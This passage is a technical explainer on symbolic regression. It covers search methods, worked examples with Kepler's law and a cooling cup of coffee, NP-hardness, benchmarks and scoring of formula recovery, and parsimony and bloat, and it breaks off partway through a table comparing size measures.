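# Symbolic regression and human-readable models: accuracy, parsimony and understandability

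## What symbolic regression does and how it searches

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for a formula to describe a set of data. The user supplies a table of measurements and a list of permitted building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and the sine function. A program then combines these blocks into formulas and looks for ones that reproduce the measured output with small error. The result is an equation that a person can write down, differentiate and compare with equations in a textbook. Physicists, chemists, engineers and medical researchers use the method for that reason. It also appeals to people who want important decisions to be based on models that others can check.

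In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation, such as the straight line y = c₁·x + c₂, and the computer finds the values of c₁ and c₂ that fit best. In symbolic regression, the program searches for the function and its constants together, as Aldeia (2025) describes in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*. The search for constants happens inside the search for a form, because a good form with badly chosen constants can look worse than a poor form with good ones.

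### Six planets

Johannes Kepler's third law is a convenient example because it is short and already known. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete one orbit. *Planetary Data*, a table on Georgia State University's HyperPhysics site, has these values for the six planets Kepler knew. Distances are in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun).

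| Planet | Distance a (AU) | Period T (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.523 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.205 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.582 | 29.42 |

In these units the law is T² = a³, or T = a·√a. The program receives only the two columns of numbers and a set of primitives, the building blocks it may use. In the planetary example, the primitives are the variable a, constants, plus, minus, times, divide and square root. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the search space as all the functions that can be built by composing the primitives, so the choice of primitives limits which functions the program can find. Without the square root, no finite combination of the rest equals a·√a, and the program could only approximate the law.

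Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the internal nodes and variables and constants at the leaves. The tree for a·√a has a multiplication sign at the top, with a on one branch and a square root on the other, and a second a below the square root. This tree has four nodes. The node count is the usual measure of a formula's size, though other measures of complexity exist.

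To score a formula, the program compares its predictions with the measurements. The standard score is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (predicted − measured)²

The simplest guess, T = a, misses Mercury by 0.146 years and Saturn by 19.8. Squaring the six misses, adding them up (438.0) and dividing by six gives 73.0. Because the size of this number depends on the units, researchers often report R², the share of the variation in the data that the formula accounts for:

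R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their mean)

For the planets the denominator is 673.4, so T = a has an R² of 1 − 438.0/673.4 = 0.35. A perfect formula scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

The next guess, T = c·a, contains a constant. Least squares gives its best value directly, as the sum of a·T divided by the sum of a², which is 348.0/122.9 = 2.83. Here are these two formulas with five others:

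| Formula for T | Node count | MSE | R² | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.50 (the mean) | 1 | 112.2 | 0 | no |
| a | 1 | 73.0 | 0.35 | yes |
| a·a | 3 | 687.6 | −5.13 | no |
| 2.83·a | 3 | 4.26 | 0.962 | yes |
| a·√a | 4 | 0.0097 | 0.99991 | yes |
| 0.993·a·√a | 6 | 0.0010 | 0.99999 | yes |
| a·(√a − 0.00246·a) | 8 | 0.00049 | 0.999996 | yes |

The straight line has an R² of 0.96, which many analysts would be happy with, yet it predicts that Earth's year lasts 2.83 years. Jupiter and Saturn dominate the squared errors, so a line that roughly fits those two can be badly wrong about the other four planets.

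The last column concerns the Pareto front. A formula drops out if another formula found so far is at least as good on both error and node count and better on one of them. The constant 7.50 drops out because T = a is equally short and more accurate, and a·a drops out because it is longer and less accurate than T = a. The remaining five formulas form the front. Their error falls more than four-hundredfold from three nodes to four, tenfold from four to six, and only twofold from six to eight. Choosing which of them to believe takes a further argument about simplicity.

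Saturn accounts for over 99 per cent of the squared error of a·√a. The law predicts a period of 29.66 years for Saturn, but the table lists 29.42. The two longer formulas have lower error almost entirely because they fit that one value more closely.

This is why practitioners fit formulas on a training set and score them on a test set that the search has not used. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) compared 25 methods, using three quarters of each dataset for training and one quarter for testing. Their Kepler dataset has six rows, which leaves only one or two planets for testing. Of the formulas the methods found for it, the nearest to Kepler's law in size and fit was 1.98·tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78, in rescaled units, with ten nodes and an R² of 1.00. Because a hyperbolic tangent levels off, this formula could never predict a period of more than about 40 years on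 the planetary figures above, so it fails for Uranus, whose period is 84 years.

Uranus and Neptune, which Kepler did not know, can serve as a test set here too, although two planets are enough only to detect a bad formula, not to rank good ones. On these planets, a·√a has a mean squared error of 0.58. The eight-node formula is twenty times more accurate on the training data but has a larger test error, 0.87. The error of 0.993·a·√a is only 0.04, because the tabulated periods of Saturn, Uranus and Neptune are all slightly shorter than the law predicts.

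### One round of genetic programming

Genetic programming, the most common kind of search, maintains a population of formulas. In each round, it varies and recombines them and keeps the better ones. Real runs involve thousands of formulas, but four are enough to show how a round works.

The program begins with random trees. Suppose it draws 2·a, a − 1, 3 + √a and a·a. Scoring them on the six planets gives errors of 18.4, 82.9, 104.0 and 687.6. Many programs also penalize larger trees at this point, but these four are about equally small.

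Next the program picks parents, often by tournament, in which it draws a few formulas at random and takes the best of them. It would pick 2·a over a·a, but it would also pick 3 + √a over a·a, even though 3 + √a is a poor formula. Sometimes letting mediocre formulas through is useful because they may contain a good part.

Crossover swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of the other. Here the program swaps the 2 in 2·a with the √a in 3 + √a. One child is √a·a, which is Kepler's law, with an error of 0.0097. The other is 3 + 2, a constant, with an error of 118.5. Mutation makes a random change to a single tree. Replacing multiplication with addition, for example, turns 2·a into 2 + a and raises the error from 18.4 to 59.3.

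The program then fits the constants by keeping each tree's form and adjusting its numbers. The formula 2·a becomes 2.83·a, and its error drops to 4.26. The mutant 2 + a becomes 4.43 + a, with an error of 53.4. The old a − 1 becomes the same formula, since subtracting −4.43 is the same as adding 4.43. The round ends with selection. If the four formulas with the lowest errors survive, the new population consists of √a·a, 2.83·a and two copies of a + 4.43.

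The example is contrived in that the right two branches met at the first attempt, but the duplicates are realistic. When variants of one decent formula fill a population, the search stops exploring other forms. To counter this, PySR, a widely used open-source program described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), has each new formula replace the oldest member of the population, whatever its score. PySR also runs many populations side by side and lets formulas migrate between them. The published settings have 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each. Every population goes through 300,000 variations, only one in a hundred of them a crossover, before the program simplifies its formulas and refits their constants.

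Simplification has to wait because the search reaches some good formulas by mutating redundant ones. In Cranmer's example, x·x − x·x is one mutation away from x·x − x·y, but simplifying it to zero too early would remove that path. Throughout the run, PySR records the most accurate formula at each node count, and the user gets the front from this record.

Early genetic programming drew constants at random instead of fitting them, and relied on evolution to keep the good ones. Aldeia calls this slow and unlikely to reach the best values. In the comparison of 25 methods, most of the top performers had an explicit step for fitting constants.

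### Other kinds of search

Exhaustive search tries every formula up to a given size. This is easy for the planets. The variable a, an adjustable constant, the four arithmetic operations and the square root can be arranged into just 50 trees with four nodes, including Kepler's law. There are 45,138 trees with eight nodes, and each further node multiplies the number by about six. Virgolin and Pissis list several programs that work this way. These programs prune duplicates and restrict the permitted forms to keep the search manageable, and they guarantee that no better formula exists within the restricted space.

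Sparse linear methods restrict the formula to a weighted sum of candidate terms. The analyst writes a long list of these terms, for instance a, a², √a and a·√a, and the program fits the weights while pushing most of them to zero. The best-known example is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which researchers use mainly for differential equations. These methods are fast, but they find Kepler's law only if the analyst included a·√a in the list.

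Neural methods use networks in different ways. In EQL the network itself becomes the formula. Its units compute functions such as sines and products, and training prunes most of the connections. Deep Symbolic Regression uses reinforcement learning to train a network to generate formulas symbol by symbol, with a reward for formulas that fit the data. AI Feynman fits an ordinary network to the data, tests that network for symmetries, and uses any it finds to split the problem into smaller ones.

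Developers train transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to go from data to formula by generating millions or billions of random formulas with matching data. Given a new table, the pre-trained network produces a candidate formula within seconds, and a conventional optimiser then refines the constants. These networks perform worse on data unlike the training examples. One reason, according to Cranmer, is that x/y and x·y differ by a single symbol but describe entirely different data, so a network cannot easily interpolate between formulas. Aldeia adds that these models accept only a limited number of input variables.

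Language-model-guided search uses the knowledge a general model has absorbed from scientific text. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026), the model proposes formula templates as short Python functions with free coefficients. A numerical routine fits the coefficients and scores the templates, and selected templates go into the next prompt. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, by Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), the model proposes single terms for a weighted sum. The program then measures how much each term contributes to accuracy on unseen data and removes the weak ones, so the model gets feedback on which part of a formula failed.

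Researchers disagree about how much of the search to leave to the language model. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several roles for the model on 74 physics equations. The model could write the formulas, judge the formulas that PySR had found, or only choose which variables, operators and formula sizes PySR should explore. Choosing what PySR explored worked best, slightly ahead of judging, and used about 4 per cent as much language-model text as LLM-SR, a system in which the model writes the formulas. Models that wrote formulas themselves were nearly perfect on familiar equations but did far worse on unusual ones, which Xie and colleagues attribute to memory. Memory may also have helped in the best-performing role, since the 74 equations come from the Feynman Lectures on Physics, and a model that recognises an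 equation can also name the right operators for it.

Their battery example is therefore more telling, because no textbook law existed. From the shift d in a lithium-ion cell's voltage curve between the 10th and 100th charging cycles, the program predicted the cell's lifetime N in cycles:

log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535·d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

The formula reached an R² of 0.83 on 40 test cells. A reader can see from it that predicted lifetime falls steeply as d rises to 0.0411 and more gently beyond that.

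Newer methods have not displaced genetic programming. Cranmer tested six programs on nine historical laws, using noisy and partly original data, with five runs per law and up to an hour per run. PySR found Kepler's law in all five runs and Deep Symbolic Regression in four. The other four programs never found it, though one, the genetic program Operon, came within a constant factor every time. The pre-trained transformer failed in all 45 of its runs. Cranmer wrote PySR and judged the results by eye, so PySR's lead calls for some caution. But genetic programs were also prominent among the leaders in the broader comparison of 25 methods, although no method won on every dataset. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes the best genetic programs as still highly competitive.

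### Why the search is hard

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their size. Written as a tree, the longest equation in the AI Feynman benchmark, a standard collection of physics formulas, has 40 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) calculates that even if the tree's exact shape were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label its nodes. A computer checking a billion labellings per second would need more than four quadrillion years to try them all.

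Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can find the best formula for every possible dataset in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A large search space alone would not imply this, because efficient algorithms exist for many problems with large search spaces.

The proof shows that a known hard problem, unbounded subset sum, can be rewritten as symbolic regression. The problem is to decide whether a target can be reached by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as one likes. With 6, 10 and 15 one can reach 31 (6 + 10 + 15), but no combination reaches 29. The second case becomes a dataset with a single row, whose inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15 and whose output is 29, with plus as the only allowed operation. Every formula is then a sum of copies of the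 inputs, so a formula with zero error exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution. A fast method for symbolic regression would therefore also solve subset sum fast. To cover formulas with arbitrary constants, Virgolin and Pissis add a second row in which all inputs and the output are zero, which forces any added constant to be zero. Neither dataset resembles real measurements, but a hardness proof needs only that such cases exist. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later reached the same conclusion from a different hard problem about trees in networks.

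In practice, the theorem rules out a general method that is both fast and certain to find the best formula. Users must either limit the search to a small space, where finding the best formula can be guaranteed, or search a large space without that guarantee. When a heuristic such as genetic programming finds no better formula, one may still exist.

The NP-hardness result implies less than people sometimes think. It describes the worst case, and the planetary example is far from that. The proof needs the number of input variables to grow without limit, so it does not support Cranmer's claim that the problem is hard even for low-dimensional data. Subset sum is also manageable when the target is small, because a computer can tabulate the totals it can reach. The theorem considers only error on the training data and gives no reward for brevity, so it does not address whether the best-fitting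 formula would work on new data or make sense to anyone.

### From BACON to language models

Attempts to automate the discovery of laws go back to the 1970s. In 1974 Donald Gerwin studied how people infer formulas from data, and three years later Pat Langley presented BACON, a program that used rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio; if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product; and if a combination stays constant, it reports a law. For the planets' distances from the sun (a) and orbital periods (T), these rules lead from a/T to a²/T and then to a³/T², which is 1 for every planet. BACON needed clean data and could find only laws its rules led to.

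John Koza made the search far more flexible in the early 1990s with genetic programming, which evolved computer programs in the form of trees. Nichael Cramer had proposed the idea in 1985, and formulas were a natural application. Symbolic regression remained a specialist subject until 2009, when Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published conservation laws that their software, Eureqa, had extracted from the recorded motion of real devices, including a chaotic double pendulum. They released Eureqa for free, and scientists in many fields tried it. It later became a commercial product and fell out of common scientific use.

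In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced AI Feynman, which recovered all 100 equations in a set from the Feynman Lectures. Earlier public software had recovered 71. The data were artificial, plentiful and nearly free of noise, unlike most laboratory data. Cranmer released PySR the same year as an open replacement for Eureqa, and researchers have since applied it to cloud cover, international trade and gravitational waves.

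Language models entered the field in 2024 with LLM-SR, in which the model writes and revises equations as programs inside an evolutionary loop. DrSR followed, and then SR-Scientist, which turns the model into an agent. Some 2026 systems give the model only part of the task. *InsightSR* (2026) adds language models to PySR, an older program that still evolves the formulas. The arrangement that won in Xie and colleagues' comparison does the same. *DIGEST* (2026) instead tunes a language model for symbolic regression, and *L2G-SR* (2026) learns how to guide one.

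## Three ways a formula can be accurate

Calling a formula accurate can mean three things. It may predict new cases well within the range of the training data (interpolation), predict well outside that range (extrapolation), or be algebraically equivalent to the formula that generated the data (symbolic recovery). A formula that matches the true one in both form and constants will also interpolate and extrapolate well, but one that interpolates almost perfectly can still have the wrong form.

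### A cooling cup of coffee

According to Newton's law of cooling, the gap between a cup of coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by the same fraction every minute. Suppose the coffee starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the gap halves every 20 minutes. After t minutes its temperature is

T = 20 + 70 · 2^(−t/20)

Someone who does not know the law measures the coffee every five minutes for half an hour and fits a quadratic by least squares:

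T = 89.8 − 2.26·t + 0.0256·t²

| Minutes | Within the training range? | Newton's law (°C) | Quadratic (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| 10 | yes | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| 20 | yes | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| 30 | yes | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| 45 | no | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| 60 | no | 28.8 | 46.4 |
| 120 | no | 21.1 | 187.2 |

During the first half hour the two formulas never differ by more than a third of a degree, and the quadratic has an R² of 0.9998 on the seven measurements. But after 44 minutes the quadratic turns upward, and at two hours it predicts that the coffee will be at 187 °C. Extra measurements at 7 or 23 minutes would not reveal this error, and neither would a random split into training and test data, because both test the formula only within the first half hour. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) fitted a polynomial to 35 minutes of cooling, and it erred in the opposite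 direction, dropping below room temperature. A formula that PySR found from the same data extrapolated better.

An extrapolation test can also fail to distinguish two formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100 the logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, a difference that slight noise would hide, and at x = 1,000 it adds only 6.9 to a million. The formulas differ clearly near zero. At x = 0.01 the square is 0.0001 and the logarithm is −4.6. An experimenter who can only increase x will never find the logarithm, even if it is the scientifically interesting term.

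How far a test goes beyond the training data matters, as well as in which direction. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports two formulas fitted to the swings of a damped pendulum. One is e^(−x)·cos(6x), an oscillation multiplied by a decay, and the other is a weighted sum of five cosines, from cos(4x) to cos(8x). Both made good predictions beyond the training data, but only the product shows a reader that the pendulum is losing energy. The sum would also fail a longer test, because all five cosines repeat every 2π. At x = 2π the sum returns to its starting height of 0.80, when the real pendulum has almost stopped.

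Researchers disagree about which test to rely on. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, call exact-match criteria brittle and use low extrapolation error as a practical proxy for recovery. The ERBench team prefers to score recovery directly, because good test data from outside the training range are hard to obtain and may not distinguish rival formulas. The proxy is reasonable for artificial problems, where the tester knows the true formula and can choose a range that exposes wrong ones. It is weaker in a laboratory, where the apparatus often limits the range.

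### Why recovery is hard to score

Scoring recovery can be difficult even when the tester has the true formula, because one function can be written in many forms. For example, x⁴ + x³ and x²·(x² + x) are equal for every x, although their expression trees differ in size. The usual check is to subtract one formula from the other and use computer algebra software to see whether the difference simplifies to zero. This cannot always work, since Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equality for all formulas built from elementary functions.

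ERBench therefore brackets the true recovery rate. A symbolic check gives a lower bound, because it counts a formula as a failure whenever the software cannot prove it equivalent to the true one. A numerical check compares the two formulas at 1,000 random points and gives an upper bound, because it may accept a formula that is only nearly right. In a trial on physics equations, both checks classified every pair correctly. The numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average and the symbolic one 2.55 seconds, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues adopted the numerical check. However, the trial was easier than a real search. The algebra software used for the symbolic check had also produced the equivalent pairs, and the non-equivalent pairs came from replacing a variable x₀ with x₀ + 1, whereas real searches produce wrong formulas that are much closer to the true one.

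Many near misses involve constants. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, composed artificial laws for the rate at which the concentration A of a chemical changes. With its constants rounded, one of them is

rate = −0.2·A² + 0.2·A² / (1 + 0.75·A⁴)

Because 0.2 occurs twice, the terms combine into −0.15·A⁶ / (1 + 0.75·A⁴), which is negative at every concentration, so the reaction only uses up the chemical. If a search fits the two constants separately and gets 0.19 and 0.21, the A² terms no longer cancel, and the formula predicts that the chemical builds up whenever A is below 0.61. An error of 5 per cent in each constant would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about the direction of the reaction.

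Strict scoring would reject this formula, while lenient scoring would accept it because its form is right. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) uses lenient scoring. One of its target laws, the BET equation for gas collecting on a surface, contains the same constant more than once, and a search that fits each occurrence separately would never make the values exactly equal.

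Other near misses contain needless constants. *Can the Eureqa symbolic regression program, computer algebra and numerical analysis help each other?* (2012) reports that Eureqa tried the expression sin(x + 6.283). Since 6.283 is 2π to three decimals, this is effectively sin(x), but a reader who misses that will see a shift in timing that does not exist. Some newer programs simplify constants automatically. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) replaces very small constants with zero and fitted values close to known physical constants with their symbols, provided the error barely changes. *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes* (2024) removes negligible constants and replaces the rest with placeholders before it compares a formula with the true one.

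Every scoring rule must specify which differences matter. ERBench ignores a constant offset or a constant factor, so 0.993·a·√a would count as a recovery of Kepler's law. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) has three grades: exact, correct with negligible extra terms, and not recovered. It treats whole-number exponents as part of a formula's form and other numbers as adjustable. Both passing grades require the error at every training point to be below a thousandth of the output's standard deviation. That threshold suits noiseless computer-generated data. On the planetary table, the limit would be about 0.01 years, and Kepler's law itself would fail because it misses Saturn's period by 0.24 years.

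### SymbolicArena

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored 15 methods separately on interpolation, extrapolation and recovery in *SymbolicArena*. They started with more than 800 tasks from older collections and kept the 664 whose true formulas a program could run and check. Testing every method on all 664 would have taken a lot of computation, so they looked for 50 tasks that would give nearly the same results. They ran four contrasting programs three times on each of the 664 tasks, then used an optimisation routine to choose 50 that covered many kinds of formula, kept a mix of difficulties and separated the four programs clearly.

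To check the selection, Zhang and colleagues ran nine methods on both the 50 tasks and the full set. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for interpolation and 0.97 for extrapolation. This check covered only numerical error, so it is less certain that the 50 tasks represent the full set for symbolic recovery.

Each of the 15 methods attempted each of the 50 tasks three times, with up to three hours per run. The training data contained no added noise, and the methods mostly ran with default or recommended settings. All scores are out of 100.

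| Method | Kind of search | Fit | Extrapolation | Symbolic fidelity | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS | tree search | 78 | 73 | 42 | 80 |
| PySR | genetic programming | 70 | 66 | 45 | 83 |
| uDSR | neural and genetic | 65 | 56 | 41 | 51 |
| FePySR | PySR with neural feature extraction | 60 | 55 | 48 | 90 |
| SymbolFit | genetic programming | 59 | 48 | 30 | 39 |
| E2ESR | pre-trained transformer | 57 | 42 | 30 | 32 |
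| RAG-SR | retrieval and evolution | 49 | 35 | 21 | 11 |
| LLM-SR | language model | 43 | 33 | 36 | 59 |
| DrSR | language model | 42 | 33 | 40 | 64 |
| PyOperon | genetic programming | 39 | 31 | 25 | 45 |
| DSO (Deep Symbolic Regression) | reinforcement learning | 39 | 34 | 43 | 80 |
| JAXSR | selection from candidate terms | 38 | 30 | 32 | 75 |
| QLattice | graph search | 35 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| gplearn | genetic programming | 31 | 25 | 28 | 54 |
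| TPSR | transformer with planning | 28 | 21 | 30 | 42 |

The fit score measures interpolation on a logarithmic scale. It starts from the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which equals 1 − R²:

fit = 100 · (2 − log₁₀ NMSE) / 14

An NMSE of 100 or more scores 0, and one of 10⁻¹² or less scores 100. Each tenfold reduction in error adds about 7 points. Always predicting the mean would score 14, and Kepler's law, which has an R² of 0.99991 on the six planets, would score 43. iMCTS scored 78, which corresponds to a typical NMSE of about 10⁻⁹, an error that few laboratory measurements could detect.

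The extrapolation score applies the same scale to test points outside the training range. Every method does worse there, but by very different amounts. PySR loses 4 points, so its typical error is about four times as large. E2ESR, the pre-trained transformer, loses 15 points, so its error grows roughly a hundredfold.

A formula gets 100 points for symbolic fidelity if the evaluator judges it equivalent to the true one. Otherwise it can still earn up to 50 points for having a similar tree, the right variables and the right operations. Because of this partial credit, the average score is not a recovery rate. iMCTS could have scored 42 by recovering 42 per cent of the formulas and earning nothing on the rest, or by recovering none and earning an average of 42 points. If its misses earned 30 points on average, its recovery rate would be 17 per cent.

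Minimality is the size of the true formula divided by the size of the formula the method found, capped at 100. It penalises formulas longer than the true one, but a shorter formula gets the full score even if it is wrong.

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 simplified the formulas and judged their equivalence after the searches had finished. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements are evidence, not proof. They audited its comparisons between repeated runs of the same method and found contradictory judgements in 3 of the 750 combinations of method and task. The model could also be very strict. In one run the true formula was sin(x₁) + sin(x₂²), and PySR returned that formula plus 0.0000000117. Claude labelled the result "not equivalent", and it scored 49 points. Under ERBench's rule, which allows constant offsets, the same result would count as a recovery.

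Verdicts like that one explain part of the gap between fit and symbolic fidelity, but the methods also rank differently on the two measures. DSO has half the fit score of iMCTS but a slightly higher symbolic score, and FePySR ranks first for symbolic fidelity but fourth for fit. Across the 15 methods, the rankings for fit and extrapolation are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, while their correlations with symbolic fidelity are between 0.57 and 0.64. This is evidence against using extrapolation as a stand-in for recovery, at least when comparing methods, because it adds little information beyond the fit score.

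Repeated runs of the same method also produce different formulas. Zhang and colleagues run each method three times per task and compute a stability score, which is zero for a task if all three formulas differ in structure. The average for iMCTS, the best-fitting method, is 23 out of 100, so on many tasks its three runs gave three structurally different formulas. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 per cent noise to the training data, PySR's fit score fell from 70 to 48 and its symbolic score from 45 to 31.

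The two language-model methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of what such methods could achieve with a current model.

### Keeping the answers secret

ERBench reports an actual recovery rate. Its public part has 10,000 formulas on which developers can train and tune their programs. The test uses 1,000 more that Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep secret. Developers download only the data for these formulas, run their programs and submit the resulting formulas to a website, which returns only overall scores. The site also shuffles the problems, rows and variables for each request to prevent anyone from working out the secret formulas through repeated submissions.

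Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five programs and a linear baseline, all with default settings. PySR recovered 29 per cent of the secret formulas and gplearn 5 per cent. Deep Symbolic Regression, Operon and the pre-trained transformer E2E recovered essentially none. PySR had recovered at least 96 per cent of 40 well-known physics equations, even from small samples. Formula size explains much of the difference. In the wider set of physics equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

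Scores for partly correct formulas are hard to interpret. One of ERBench's measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of subexpressions that two formulas share by the number that occur in either. If the true formula is (x + y)·z and the proposed formula is (x + y) + z, they share x, y, z and x + y out of six subexpressions, which gives 0.67. PySR averaged 0.49 on this measure and Deep Symbolic Regression 0.28. Linear regression recovered none of the true formulas, yet it scored 0.25 and beat both Operon and the transformer. Its formulas are short and contain the right variables, so they get a partial score without capturing the law.

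Language models add another difficulty, because they may have memorised the answer. When Shojaee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures, its error fell abruptly within the first few attempts, whereas a genuine search would improve gradually. They built LLM-SRBench so that reciting memorised equations would not work. Of its 239 tasks, 111 take a textbook equation and solve it for a different variable. For example, the magnetic moment of a circling charge, μ = q·v·r/2, becomes a formula for speed, v = 2·μ/(q·r). The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones, as in the reaction law above. Shojaee and colleagues also tested language models given a description of each problem but no data. The best of these, GPT-4o-mini, found 7 per cent of the rearranged equations and almost none of those with invented terms.

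A language model judges recovery here too, but more leniently than in SymbolicArena. In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), GPT-4o receives both formulas without their constants and decides whether any choice of constants would make them equivalent. It agreed with human judges on 94.6 per cent of 130 problems. By this standard, the reaction formula with 0.19 and 0.21 counts as recovered, although it gets the direction of the reaction wrong at low concentrations.

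In 2025 the best results were 31.5 per cent on the rearranged equations and 28.1 per cent on the invented ones, using language models that are now long out of date. Some recent work on the benchmark reports numerical accuracy instead. *RISR* (2026) follows the earlier system SR-Scientist in counting the tasks on which predictions fall within 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the true values, inside and outside the training range. These counts measure interpolation and extrapolation, and a high count does not establish that a program found the law.

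The benchmark's protection against memorisation may also be weakening. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) uses only the invented equations because models may have memorised more of the rearranged ones. The whole benchmark has been public since 2025, so newer models could have been trained on its formulas. ERBench avoids that problem by keeping its formulas secret, but its first published results include no method based on a general language model. It is still unknown how often the strongest current models recover formulas they cannot have seen.

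### When nobody knows the true formula

With real data, the true formula is usually unknown. Xie and colleagues could measure the error of the battery formula in the previous section on new cells, but nobody can score its recovery. The ERBench team argues that the most credible program for finding unknown laws is the one that most reliably recovers known ones. That is a sensible way to choose a program, but it gives limited support to any single formula the program returns. PySR, which leads the ERBench results, still gives a wrong answer about seven times in ten on problems where a compact true formula exists. Kahlmeyer and colleagues themselves warn that programs tuned to such problems may struggle with the messier relationships of economics and the social sciences.

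For some purposes the form of the formula does not matter. An engineer who needs the coffee's temperature only during the first half hour can safely use the quadratic. The form matters when readers treat the parts of a formula as parts of the process. Read that way, the quadratic implies that something begins to heat the coffee after 44 minutes, and the tanh formula for Kepler's data implies an upper limit on how long any planet's orbit can take. Both formulas are easy to read and fit their training data closely, but they misstate how the data arose.

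Users can catch some of these errors before they rely on a formula. They can repeat the search from different random starting points and check whether it finds the same structure each time. If several structures fit equally well, the most useful new measurement is one where their predictions differ most. For the coffee, a single reading after an hour would distinguish the two formulas, since Newton's law predicts 29 °C and the quadratic predicts 46 °C.

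## Parsimony as a count of symbols

Most symbolic regression programs favour small formulas, and most measure size by counting symbols. One reason to keep formulas small is the hope that people can read them. But programs would have to limit size even if nobody read the results, because without a limit, genetic programming produces formulas that keep growing after they have stopped improving.

### Why formulas grow

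Researchers call this growth bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is the score that decides which formulas survive. For example, a search that has found Kepler's law, a·√a, may move on to a·√a + (a − a), which has eight nodes instead of four and makes the same predictions.

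Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) review several explanations for bloat in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*. One is that any given function can be written in far more long ways than short ones. Once improvements become rare, the search mostly moves among rewritings of its best formula, and most of those are longer. Another is that crossover damages formulas more often than it improves them. In a·√a + 0·(a + 3), a swap inside the brackets doesn't change the result, so the padding shields the part that works, though it also makes a helpful change less likely. A third explanation is that useless branches may spread because they are attached to good ones. All three depend on selection for accuracy, and a 1994 experiment supports that, since formulas did not bloat when selection ignored fitness.

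Bloat slows the search, because the program must evaluate every node on every row of data. It also makes formulas harder to read. Overfitting is a related problem, but it comes from extra parts that change the predictions, like those in the eight-node planetary formula. Adding (a − a) to Kepler's law does not make it overfit, because the predictions stay the same.

### Limits, penalties and trade-offs

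The simplest remedy for bloat is to cap the number of nodes or the depth of the tree, but the user has to guess the limit in advance. A limit of three nodes would exclude a·√a, while a limit of 50 would still allow plenty of bloat.

Another remedy is parsimony pressure, which makes selection itself favour smaller formulas. In its usual form, the program adds a penalty to the error:

score = MSE + λ · (node count)

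On the planetary data, a·√a scores best if λ is between about 0.004 and 4.25. With a smaller λ, a longer formula scores best, and with a larger one, the straight line 2.83·a does. This range depends on the units. Changing the periods from years to days multiplies every squared error by about 133,000, so with λ = 1 the best formula changes from Kepler's law to the eight-node formula. A gentler version, lexicographic parsimony pressure, uses size only to break ties between equally accurate formulas. It would remove the (a − a), but it would never prefer a less accurate formula because it is shorter.

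A program can also treat size as a second objective and keep the whole Pareto front, as PySR does. Vladislavleva (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming*, prefers this approach because nobody has to decide beforehand how much accuracy a symbol is worth. The user still has to decide when choosing a formula from the front. The approach can also hinder the search. Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability degeneration in multi-objective genetic programming for symbolic regression*, found that copies of very simple formulas take over most of the population in the early rounds of NSGA-II, a popular algorithm for handling several objectives.

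### Two formulas, seven measures

All these remedies need a definition of size, and the common definitions can rank the same two formulas in opposite orders. For example, f(g(h(x))) nests three functions, while f(x) + h(x)·g(x) applies each of them directly to x. If f is the exponential, g the sine and h the square root, the formulas are e^(sin √x) and e^x + √x·sin x.

| Measure | e^(sin √x) | e^x + √x·sin x |
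|---|---|---|
| Node count | 4 | 8 |
| Tree depth, in levels | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 10 | 22 |
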